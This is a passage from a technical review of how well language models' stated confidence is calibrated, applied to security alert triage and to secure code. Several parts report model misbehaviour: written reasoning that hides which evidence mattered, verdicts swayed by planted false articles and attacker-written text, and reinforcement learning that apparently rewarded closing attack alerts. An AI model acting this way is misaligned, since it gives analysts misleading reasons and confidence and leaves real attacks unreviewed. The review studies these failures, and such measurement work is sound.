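| Test set and model | Claims right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant figure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, after the format stage | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.61 |
| FactBench, after all stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.67 |
| Biographies, original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.69 |
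| Biographies, after all stages | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.68 |

CURE made many more claims correct, which was its main purpose, but its confidence figures are less impressive. On both test sets, the trained model would have had a better Brier score if it had stated its overall accuracy for every claim. On biographies, its ECE was worse than the original model's. Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model's low accuracy and uniformly low confidence, but the original model's figures also separated true from false claims slightly better. The two models' figures are not quite comparable, because the original model's were computed from word probabilities, while the trained model stated its confidence directly.

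The figures can still help sort claims, and a user can set a threshold below which the system drops a claim. In triage, dropping a reason could be risky, because a doubtful statement that the account's owner is abroad may matter more to the verdict than three certain ones.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, and about 95% of the confidence figures rose above 0.9. As training made more claims correct, high confidence became the easy way to earn the reward. A SOC that trains a triage model on mostly harmless alerts could have the same problem.

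### Figures for sentences, during and after writing

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) skipped the splitting step and trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. One version of the training rewarded the model for matching a fact-checker's scores and penalized confident mistakes especially heavily. The other trained it on pairs of responses with identical sentences, one with the fact-checker's scores and one with random wrong scores.

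Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on descriptions of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. They were tested on held-out subjects from this dataset, WildHallu, and on two other datasets, a set of biographies and PopQA. GPT-4o graded each sentence against Wikipedia or search results. On a sample of 312 sentences, its grades correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human graders' scores.

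Before training, Llama's scores were almost unrelated to the truth, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.09. Its ECE on WildHallu was still only 0.060, another case where scores looked calibrated but could not separate true from false. Training raised the correlations to between 0.57 and 0.69, similar to or somewhat higher than those of LUQ, a method that compares several sampled responses. LUQ had a much higher ECE (0.215 to 0.295) and took about 20 times as long.

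The study also compared scores written during generation with scores added to a finished text, one sentence at a time.

| Test set | Training | ECE, during | ECE, finished text | Rank correlation, during | Rank correlation, finished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | Reward | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| WildHallu | Pairs | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Biographies | Reward | 0.111 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
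| Biographies | Pairs | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | Reward | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| PopQA | Pairs | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Scores written during generation ranked the sentences slightly better in most cases, while scores on finished text had lower ECE in four of six cases. But the original model wrote the finished texts and the trained model wrote the others, so the difference may come from the sentences rather than from when they were scored.

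When Zhang and colleagues also hid the earlier scores while the reward-trained model scored the next sentence, the rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They conclude that earlier scores help the model to focus on the current sentence. The correlation may also have fallen because the model had learned a format in which the scores were always visible. Either way, the figure on the third reason in an alert may depend partly on the figures above it. A SOC could check this by shuffling the reasons and asking the model to score them again.

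The right confidence figure can also depend on whether a model states it before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the right figure beforehand is 0.6 every time, but afterwards it should be high for the successful attempts and low for the others. Training each figure on its own target cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on maths problems by 52.5% compared with the best single-figure method. These figures covered whole answers, but the distinction applies to reasons too. Before a log search, a figure on "this device is new" is a forecast of what the search will find, and afterwards it should reflect what the search found.

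However, a later figure does not always contain new information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had a forecasting model answer questions with and without written reasoning. Its confidence on each question was nearly the same both ways, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

### When wording and internal confidence agree

Reasoning steps often express confidence in words, such as "clearly" or "perhaps", and not in numbers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how well the wording of each step fits the model's internal confidence:

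F = 1 − |D − C|

*D* is the confidence the wording conveys, which Gemini 2.5 Flash rates from 0 to 1. *C* is an estimate of the model's internal confidence in the step. If both are 0.9, *F* is 1. If *D* is 0.9 and *C* is 0.4, *F* is 0.5.

The formula does not measure whether a step is true. A false step scores 1 if the model words it confidently and is internally confident about it, while a true step with hesitant wording can score 0.5. DeepSeek-R1-8B, for example, correctly answered 63% of problems from a mathematics competition but only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. Yet its overall agreement scores on the two sets were nearly the same (0.79 and 0.76 with one estimate of *C*).

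The estimate of *C* is also uncertain. Gani and colleagues used three:

- one based on how sharply the model's probabilities favoured particular next words
- one that combined word probabilities with the model's internal activity and carried confidence over from earlier steps
- one that restarted the model just before the step ten times and counted how often it continued consistently

Across steps, the first had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the wording, the second 0.21 and the third 0.16. The first is a raw score divided by eight and capped at 1, rather than a probability, and a different divisor would have changed *F*.

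A model's cautious wording can be a matter of style. When other researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning examples, the confidence its wording conveyed on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 by the first estimate. So when an analyst reads "this might be a false alarm, let me check again" in a model's reasoning, the model may still be confident in its verdict.

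### Whether confidence follows the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested confidence under conditions closer to an investigation. They gave models the same problem with different parts of the evidence, had them answer ten times from each part, and counted the correct answers. Confidence should match that success rate and change with it when evidence is added or removed.

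One medical case concerns a newborn with a bowel obstruction, and the diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which nerve cells are missing from part of the bowel. The model was Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence | Right answers in ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

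The X-ray shows an obstruction but not its cause, which the biopsy identifies. The untrained model's confidence, computed from its choice between answering and asking for more evidence, was close to 1 throughout. After the model was trained to match its confidence to the success rates, its confidence rose sharply only when the biopsy arrived, although its confidence of 0.50 with the history alone was still too high.

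Ordinary calibration tests can miss this problem, because a constant 0.6 for the first and last rows would count as calibrated. Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success. For stated confidence, this correlation was between 0.10 and 0.41 for Kimi K2.6 and two Qwen models on three data sets. Li and colleagues' training method raised it to between 0.45 and 0.72.

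More evidence can also raise confidence without making the answer easier to find. Some of the study's questions required three paragraphs, each needed to understand the next. Given only the first two, the untrained model's confidence was 0.71, but it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. After training, its confidence was 0.16. A triage model could make the same mistake when given a long list of suspicious facts that a business trip could also explain.

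Some triage prompts use a single confidence figure for both whether the verdict is right and whether more evidence is needed. In the prompt that Tsegai and colleagues print, a confidence below 0.5 means that the model would prefer more evidence but has to commit to a verdict. A stated 0.4 is therefore partly a request for another search, not just a 40% chance that the verdict is right.

### Withholding one reason at a time from an alert

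The same test would work on the example alert, with one fact withheld in each run. With the invented rates used earlier, the correct probabilities of an attack are:

| Withheld | Independent reasons | Device and country share a business trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Unknown device | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| New country | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Download volume | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Unknown device and new country | 0.05 | 0.05 |

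When the reasons are independent, withholding the device causes the largest drop, followed by the country and the downloads, which matches the order of the figures in the example record (0.9, 0.8 and 0.7). In the business-trip case, withholding the downloads causes the largest drop and withholding the country changes nothing. The likelihood ratios of the single facts are the same in both cases, so figures that are right for each fact separately can still rank the facts wrongly by their effect on the verdict. The tester should also withhold pairs, because the device and the country together account for most of the case against the employee, even where removing the country alone changes nothing (last row).

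The tester has to delete every trace of the fact, because a new device, for example, may appear in several log entries. The tester also has to delete the fact rather than replace it with "familiar device", which would be evidence against an attack. The test set needs harmless alerts as well as attacks, because a model that calls everything malicious would be right every time on a real attack, even with all the evidence withheld.

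Sarfati and colleagues ran this kind of test on forecasts, removing one news article at a time. They ran each prompt three times and repeated the original prompts, to separate the effect of the article from random variation. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so a reader could not have told from the reasoning that the article mattered.

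They also added a false article to each of 489 questions. The model followed the false article and cited it in 81% of cases, and followed it without mentioning it in another 2.5%. A citation therefore doesn't indicate that the model checked whether the source was accurate, which is a concern when an attacker can write some of the evidence.

A model's verdict may stay the same after a cited fact is removed for several reasons. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes evidence over several rounds and measures how soon a fact-checking model stops giving a definite verdict. If the model still gives one after the first round, it may have cited the wrong evidence or hardly relied on it. If it still gives one with all the evidence removed, the verdict probably comes from what the model learned in training.

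### Truth, support and the missing test on alerts

The claim-level and sentence-level tests check confidence only against whether a statement is true. Good results on biographies are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge how strongly a fact points to an attack. They are also an imperfect guide to how well a triage model can judge truth, because the models in these tests mostly wrote facts from memory, whereas a triage model can read many of its facts directly from the logs.

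*Double-Calibration* (2026) links confidence in the evidence to confidence in the answer. A small model finds facts in a database and gives them a confidence figure. A larger model uses the facts and that figure to produce an answer with its own confidence figure. Neither figure shows how much weight a single fact has in the answer.

A brief search of research papers found no direct test of whether confidence figures for individual reasons in security alerts are calibrated. The triage systems it found, such as Canale's, collect one confidence figure for the verdict rather than one for each reason.

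The nearest design is a banking system for triaging money-laundering alerts, described in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). It also gives a single confidence figure, but it requires a citation for every factual claim, checks that the cited evidence exists, and separates evidence that supports the verdict from evidence that contradicts it or is missing. With a record in that form, a tester could at least check whether the model correctly labelled each reason as supporting or contradicting the verdict.

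## Tests of stated confidence on security tasks

Three studies from 2026 recorded models' stated confidence on security work. Two used alerts, and the third used code that the models had written. In all three, the confidence figures applied to whole answers, not to single reasons, although one study also checked the events that models cited to support a verdict. Two of the three compared stated confidence with accuracy, and in both it was a weak guide to whether the model was right.

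### Verdicts on alerts from a simulated company

Canale modelled the simulated network on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The network has 200 employees with 343 devices and produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The simulation adds 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups or engineers using emergency access during an outage. It records which events belong to each attack, so every alert has a reliable label.

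Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, triaged the alerts from a two-day run. Each could answer "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". The results cover 114 of the alerts, of which 65 came from attacks and 49 were false alarms.

The stated confidences had Brier scores of 0.25 for one model and 0.18 for the other, and the order in which Canale lists the models suggests that the first score is flash-lite's and the second Gemini 4's. If every alert left open counts as a "malicious" verdict, flash-lite handled 65% of the 114 alerts correctly and Gemini 4 handled 72%. Giving every alert a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would then have scored about 0.23 for flash-lite and 0.20 for Gemini 4. By this rough comparison, flash-lite's stated confidences were slightly worse than a constant and Gemini 4's were slightly better.

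Before an alert reaches the language model, conventional software combines weak signals into a risk score. Canale reports Brier scores of 0.24 for a basic version of this software and 0.10 for the best one, which also spreads risk between linked accounts and devices. These aren't directly comparable with the two language models' Brier scores, which are much higher (worse) than 0.10. The software's Brier scores measure how well it predicts whether an alert is an attack, while the language models' measure how well their confidence predicts whether their own verdicts are right.

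The best version also had an easier mix of alerts. In the two-day run, 90% of its alerts came from attacks, so stating 0.9 for every alert would have given a Brier score of 0.09. For the basic version, 57% came from attacks, and stating 0.57 for every alert would have given 0.245. If the mix was similar in the runs behind the reported Brier scores, neither version's confidence scores were clearly better than a constant. Canale describes the confidence scores as a way to rank alerts, not as probabilities.

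### Raising the threshold for closing from 0.7 to 0.9

Canale's stricter closing rule added a second condition to the 0.9 threshold, a risk score below 0.9 from the earlier software. The results for flash-lite under the two rules were:

| | Confidence of 0.7 or more | Confidence of 0.9 or more, and risk below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts that showed part of an attack | 31 of 59 | 17 of 59 |
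| Detected attacks left with no alert | 17 of 39 | 11 of 39 |
| False alarms sent to analysts per day | 2.7 | 7.3 |

The stricter rule kept 21 more alerts open over the day and a half that Canale scored. Of these, 14 showed part of an attack and 7 were false alarms, so reviewing the extra alerts is worthwhile for a SOC.

However, Flash-lite's "benign" verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 or above were right at most 72% of the time, even on alerts with lower risk scores. Sixty alerts still met the stricter conditions for closing, and at least 17 of them (28%) showed part of an attack.

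Attacks made up 67% of the alerts the stricter rule kept open and only 28% of those it let the model close, so the rule did pick out weaker verdicts. But Canale did not test the two conditions separately, so the risk score may explain part of the difference. The risk condition can help by itself. One fine-tuned model stated 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence condition never applied, yet the stricter rule still raised the share of attacks that reached analysts from 50.1% to 51.6%.

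Canale repeated the comparison with Gemini 4 in a more complete system, over three two-day runs with 209 attacks. The stricter rule raised the share of attacks that reached analysts from 58.7% to 60.7%, a gain of four attacks, and added 2.5 false alarms a day.

That system guarded against missed attacks mostly by limiting what the model could decide. The earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's answer because they triggered severe signals or high-risk alerts. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks still reached analysts through another alert. In three later runs, it lost four attacks.

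High confidence in "malicious" verdicts was not fully reliable either. Canale simulated a response system that isolated an account or machine whenever the model answered "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. It isolated 16 a day, including two where the activity was harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 14 a day, with 1.3 mistakes. At least 9% of the isolations were therefore still wrong, compared with at most 5% if confidence of 0.95 or more were well calibrated. These rates are based on only two or three mistakes in total, from a short run.

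Automatic isolation contained attacks faster than a simulated team that reviewed every alert (a median of 9 minutes, compared with 29), but it contained fewer attacks (17, compared with 32). It left only 6 alerts a day for people to review, compared with 76 for the team.

Text under an attacker's control can also sway a model's verdict, and the stricter rule reduced this problem without removing it.

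### Models that always state 0.9

Canale also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware, on 1,208 labelled alerts. The fine-tuned model gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, copying the constant from its training examples. Some versions then went through reinforcement learning, but the reward depended on the verdict and the cited events, not on the confidence, so this stage didn't encourage the model to change the figure.

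The table compares three versions on the same 253 attack alerts and 159 false alarms. Canale left some attack types out of the training data to test how the models handled unfamiliar attacks. The last column is calculated from the counts in the others.

| Training | Familiar attacks closed | Unfamiliar attacks closed | False alarms closed | "Benign" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
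| One pass through the examples | 11% | 36% | 89% | 75% |
| Two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% | 90% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning | 34% | 86% | 99% | 55% |

All three versions stated a confidence of 0.9 throughout, although their "benign" verdicts were right between 55% and 90% of the time. The two-pass version's confidence matched its accuracy on these verdicts only by coincidence. A different mix of attacks and false alarms would change its accuracy but not its stated confidence.

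The reinforcement learning result in the table is the worst of six runs. In the other five, the models closed between 43% and 71% of the unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 36% before reinforcement learning. Canale suggests that the reward may have encouraged the models to close alerts, because closing an alert earned a higher reward than sending it for review whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. This was hard to check because the constant confidence figure did not show the probability the model assigned to an attack.

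In one run of the complete system, the stricter rule's confidence condition stopped 26 closures by flash-lite and none by the fine-tuned models. Of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's verdict, the one-pass version missed 15, a version with reinforcement learning missed 4, and the two-pass version missed none.

This fault is easy to detect by counting how many different figures a model states over a few hundred alerts. Using agreement between repeated runs as the confidence figure may not be better, at least at temperature 0, which minimises random variation. When Canale repeated a triage run at that setting, all 169 verdicts stayed the same, so this method would have given every verdict a confidence of 1.0, including the wrong ones.

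### Cited events and wrong verdicts

When Canale's two Gemini models listed the events behind a verdict, every event they cited was in the evidence. But on real attacks, only 56% of the events that flash-lite cited and 68% of those that Gemini 4 cited were part of the attack. The rest were log entries about something else.

Such a citation is not always a mistake, because an ordinary login can be a useful comparison. The percentages also depend on the share of available events that belonged to the attack. Each alert came with up to 25 events, and if half of them were part of the attack, citing events at random would score 50% on average.

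Better citations did not guarantee better verdicts. On a separate set of 186 attack alerts, the results were:

| Model | Cited events that belonged to the attack | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 46% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 67% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 99% | 16% |

In this test, Canale had trained Qwen3-4B on all the attack types. The fine-tuned versions cited almost only events from the attack, but they wrongly closed between a sixth and a quarter of the attack alerts. Their written summaries did not help identify these mistakes, because they repeated a template from the training examples. A confidence figure on each citation could therefore be accurate even when the verdict was wrong.

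A simulation like this would be well suited to testing a model's confidence in each reason it gives. The model could output a probability that each cited event belongs to the attack, and the tester could check each event against the simulation's records.

### Searches that find nothing

In most of Canale's tests, software selected the events for the model. ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built, gives the model a single alert and lets it search for the rest. The main test used 1,247 alerts from four days of replayed logs, 225 from attacks and 1,022 harmless. GPT-4.1 investigated them in five ways:

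- **Direct-Prompt:** the model reads the alert, makes up to three searches and answers.
- **ReAct:** the result of each search guides the next, up to a limit of five.
- **Self-Consistency:** the model runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- **Self-Refine:** the model criticises its own investigation and revises the verdict.
- **Chain-of-Verification:** the model writes checking questions and answers them before revising the verdict.

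Direct-Prompt missed the fewest attack alerts, at 40.4%. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, at 70.2%, although it used more than six times as much text per alert.

Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations whose searches returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

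In this sample, an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless, although the models treated it as evidence. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended with the alert closed. The alert was harmless in 937 of them, or 82%, which was also the share of harmless alerts in the whole sample. These alerts were therefore no more likely to be harmless than alerts picked at random (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

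Empty searches don't necessarily cause wrong verdicts, since harder alerts might lead to both. But a comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that empty searches contributed to the wrong verdicts. ReAct missed more attacks overall and ended up with no records much more often. On the 120 attack alerts where both approaches found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct.

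A search can find nothing because nothing happened, or because the query named the wrong account, covered the wrong hours or looked in a system that does not log the activity. If a model gives "no related suspicious activity found" as a reason for closing an alert, with a confidence of 0.95, the statement may be true and still be weak evidence that the alert is harmless. The escalation record should therefore list what the model searched for, so that an analyst can judge whether the search would have found an attack.

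Asking the model to reconsider made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones. Claude did much better when it re-examined astronomical alerts with low self-scores, so a second look can help in some settings. But a SOC should test this kind of review before using it on low-confidence verdicts.

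Disagreement between the approaches was more informative. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were escalated by at least one of the five approaches, compared with only 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (14%). Escalating every alert that any approach flagged would have caught far more attacks than the best single approach, but it would have required five investigations per alert.

### Confidence at three stages of an investigation

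Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the investigation between three roles, each played by the same language model. It produces three confidence figures:

1. The strategist searches the logs and proposes a verdict. Its confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports the proposal.
2. The adversary reads the proposal and the evidence, but not the strategist's reasoning. Its figure, the challenge strength, describes how strongly the evidence counts against the proposal.
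3. The judge reads everything and either gives the final verdict or asks for another round of searches. Its confidence is meant to reflect the quality of the evidence for that verdict.

In one example, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The strategist proposed that this was an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person. The adversary replied that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, with a challenge strength of 0.85. The judge correctly closed the alert, with a confidence of 0.90.

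The three figures cannot all be probabilities based on the same evidence, because a 95% chance of an attack is incompatible with an 85% chance that the proposal is wrong. The adversary's prompt defines its figure as a rating, with 0.7 to 0.9 for a real problem with the proposal, 0.4 to 0.6 for ambiguous evidence, and 0.1 to 0.3 for a weak objection. An analyst who saw these figures side by side would need to know what each one meant.

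The judge is supposed to weigh the evidence and not use the figures as thresholds. But its prompt tells it to treat a challenge with a figure below 0.4 as near agreement, so the adversary's figure probably has some influence.

Challenge strength almost perfectly predicted the judge's decisions. It was 0.8 or more in all 31 cases where the judge overturned the strategist, and 0.2 or less in the 1,216 cases where it did not. All 31 reversals were correct, but 19 of the upheld verdicts were wrong even though their challenge strength was also low.

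| Strategist's proposal | Number | Challenge of 0.8 or more | Challenge of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,197 | 0 | 1,197 |
| Wrong: escalate a harmless alert | 43 | 31 | 12 |
| Wrong: close an attack alert | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Counting the challenge only as high or low gives an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting wrong proposals. That is good compared with the other tests, but the only benefit was in avoiding false alarms. An analyst using the figure to look for wrongly closed alerts would have found none of the seven.

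Tsegai and colleagues print the prompts for all three roles in an appendix, but they report no calibration results for any of the figures.

### What reduced the missed attacks

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, compared with 40.4% for Direct-Prompt. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other approaches sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. Of the 1,017 alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless, which would meet the CrowdStrike analysts' 98% standard.

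The adversary and the judge cut the false alarms from 43 to 12 but did not produce the drop in misses. All 31 of the judge's reversals changed an escalation into a closure, so the strategist's proposals had already missed exactly the same seven attacks.

To see what each role contributed, the team removed some of them on a subset of 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones.

| Roles | Missed attack alerts | False alarms |
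|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and adversary, who decides | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The strategist alone missed no more attacks than the complete system. None of these versions kept the roles but removed the confidence figures, so the results don't show that the figures caused any of the improvement.

The strategist's instructions are a more likely cause. They state that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that a lack of related events does not show that an alert is harmless. They also tell the model to try different search terms and time windows when a search finds little. For every attack alert that reached a final verdict in AIDA, at least one search had returned records. A simple test would be to give Direct-Prompt the same instructions.

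The sample was also easier to classify than it appears. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on another network broken links would set off the same rules. But the sample contained few cases where the same rule fired on both attacks and harmless activity, which is where an analyst most needs a reliable confidence figure.

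Even a perfect investigator would be uncertain about some alerts. Three of the attack alerts came from log lines that also appeared in harmless activity, differing only in the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. A calibrated confidence for such an alert depends on how often the line comes from an attack, unless the surrounding events show whether this one did.

In a second recorded scenario with 337 alerts, AIDA found 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the attack alert it missed, the strategist's search returned only the original alert. The strategist proposed closing the alert, and the adversary and the judge agreed. Agreement between the roles is weak support for a verdict because they all depend on the same searches.

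The results also depended heavily on the model. With the same roles and instructions, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-4.1 each found 50 of the 54 attack alerts in the subset, while Llama 3.1 8B found five.

### Confidence that code is secure

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether models can identify insecure code that they wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks that invite a known type of vulnerability. Automatic tests checked whether each program worked and whether it resisted a sample attack. Programs counted as secure only if they did both, and only 6% to 17% did.

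The study obtained confidence in four ways:

- **Stated confidence.** A separate request asked the model for the probability that its code was secure.
- **Token probability.** The researchers combined the probabilities that the model had given to the pieces of text in the program.
- **Share of samples.** The model wrote 20 programs for each task, and the share that passed the security tests became the confidence for all 20.
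- **Reasoning first.** The model listed possible vulnerabilities before it stated a confidence.

The ECE of each method was as follows. Temperature controls how much random variation there is in a model's output.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | not available |
| Share of samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
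| Reasoning first, temperature 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning first, temperature 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The share of samples comes from the same test results that the researchers then used to judge it, so it is bound to be accurate and the zeros do not reflect any skill. It is also the same for all 20 programs for a task, so it cannot identify the secure ones. Token probability measures how predictable a program's text is, and insecure code can be very predictable because it is common in the training data.

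Reasoning first did much better at higher temperatures, but mainly because the confidence figures fell. At a temperature of 0.6, GPT-4o-mini had a Brier score of 0.15. Only 14% of its programs were secure at that setting, so stating 0.14 every time would have earned a better score of 0.12.

Ordinary stated confidence does even worse in the same comparison. The three models had Brier scores of 0.38, 0.26 and 0.37, where lower is better. Giving every program a confidence equal to the model's overall share of secure programs would have scored 0.12, 0.14 and 0.06.

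Siddiq and colleagues also measured what they call False Trust, the percentage of all programs that were insecure but that a model rated at least 0.8 for security. The error rate among only the highly rated programs must be higher. Assuming that every secure program was also rated at least 0.8 gives a lower limit for that error rate.

| Model | Secure programs | Rated at least 0.8 but insecure | Insecure share of programs rated at least 0.8 |
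|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 33.9% | at least 71% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 17% | 17.5% | at least 51% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 38.3% | at least 86% |

For all three models, a program with a high security rating was more likely to be insecure than secure. A developer who skipped reviewing such programs would miss most of the insecure ones among them.

Part of this apparent overconfidence comes from the wording of the question. The researchers told the models to assume that the code worked, but labeled broken code as insecure. Suppose 40% of a model's programs work, and 35% of those resist the attack. A model that answered 0.35 would be right, but it would look overconfident by 0.21 because only 14% of all its programs would count as secure. Consistent with this, calibration improved when the researchers kept only the programs that worked. A triage test could go wrong in the same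 way if the prompt covered only successful attacks but the labels included failed attempts.

Results were worse on larger projects. In 125 tasks across four programming languages, the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real software with many files. The ECE for stated confidence rose to between 0.70 and 0.73. Between 70% and 83% of all repairs were insecure despite receiving a security rating of at least 0.8. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the study compares these results with figures for the short programs that are somewhat lower than those above, such as a False Trust of 16.9% for GPT-4o-mini instead of 33.9%.

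Confidence was also of little use for choosing which programs to repair. The researchers first corrected the confidence figures using a separate set of tasks, then sent programs with low confidence back to the model. The model's revisions removed few vulnerabilities and often broke working code.

### From test conditions to a working SOC

The three studies differ in what the model had to judge and in how common each answer was.

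| | Canale | Tsegai and colleagues | Siddiq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Alerts from a simulated company | Alerts from recorded logs of a staged attack | Programs the model wrote |
| Evidence | Up to 25 selected events | Whatever the model finds | The complete program, or part of a larger project |
| Source of the labels | The simulation's own records | Documented attack steps | Automatic tests |
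| Mix | 57% attacks | 18% attacks | 6% to 17% secure |
| Comparison of confidence with accuracy | Brier scores | None | ECE, Brier score and False Trust |

The code study has by far the most data on calibration, but its task is the least like triage. A short program contains nearly everything needed to decide whether it is secure, and a test can settle the question. The right verdict on an alert about an employee's login may depend on a business trip that isn't recorded in any log. The study also used older models than Canale did. Its results are a good reason to distrust untested figures, but they don't show how large the error would be on alerts.

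Canale's alerts are much closer to those in a SOC, but far too many of them came from attacks, which greatly affects calibration. Under the stricter rule, flash-lite closed 17 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack (29%) and 38 of the 49 false alarms (78%). If it closed the same shares of 10,000 alerts of which 1% were attacks, it would close 29 attack alerts and about 7,700 harmless ones. Its "benign" verdicts with stated confidence of 0.9 or above would then be right 99.6% of the time, instead of at most 72%.

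The same model with the same figures would have gone from overconfident to underconfident, and it would still close 29% of the attack alerts. A SOC that checked only whether verdicts at 0.9 were right 90% of the time would see nothing wrong. The SOC also has to measure the share of attack alerts that the model closes.

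## Confidence from a separately trained model, tested on a security company's detections

Khanna and colleagues trained a second model, the calibrator, to judge the first model's verdicts instead of asking the first model to rate its own. They tested both models together on real detections from a large security operations center (SOC). The resulting confidence applies to the verdict, not to individual reasons. The system closed far more harmless detections than a simpler baseline, but it also closed more malicious ones than the analysts would accept. When the system and baseline are compared at similar precision, most of the system's advantage on harmless detections disappears.

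### The detections and the classifier

The detections all came from Windows computers, and analysts had labelled each one as malicious or benign. Khanna and colleagues split the data by time, using 388,336 detections from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks for validation, and 42,686 from the following week for testing. This is a harder test than a random split because software and attacks change from week to week, but it is closer to how a SOC would use the system.

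Each detection lists the program's command line, the programs that started it and how common the file is. Some fields contain information that many SOCs would lack, such as notes from CrowdStrike's threat hunters and the percentage of detections that earlier proved to be real threats, which works much like a base rate. In one example, a code injection alert concerned PowerPoint, which Windows had started in the normal way. The percentage was zero, the classifier labelled the detection "benign", and the calibrator gave that label a confidence of 0.99.

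The classifier is Nemotron-3-Nano, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters. The team optimised its prompt automatically, fine-tuned it on its own successful reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. On detections from the test week, its accuracy was 66.1% with the optimised prompt alone and 82.6% after all the training. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models tested, got 66.6% on a sample of 1,000 detections.

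Simple numeric rules may do nearly as well as the classifier. When the team optimised the prompt only for accuracy, the optimiser produced rules such as calling a detection benign if the file was common enough. These rules reached 87.5% accuracy, while the finished classifier peaked at 87.7% on validation data. Khanna and colleagues rejected the rules as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, and did not report the rules' accuracy in the test week.

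### Why reasoning first spoils the label's probability

The classifier's reasoning determines the verdict before the classifier writes it, so the probability of the verdict word is near 1. If ten runs on the same detection produced "malicious" seven times and "benign" three times, the probability of the verdict word would still be near 1 in every run.

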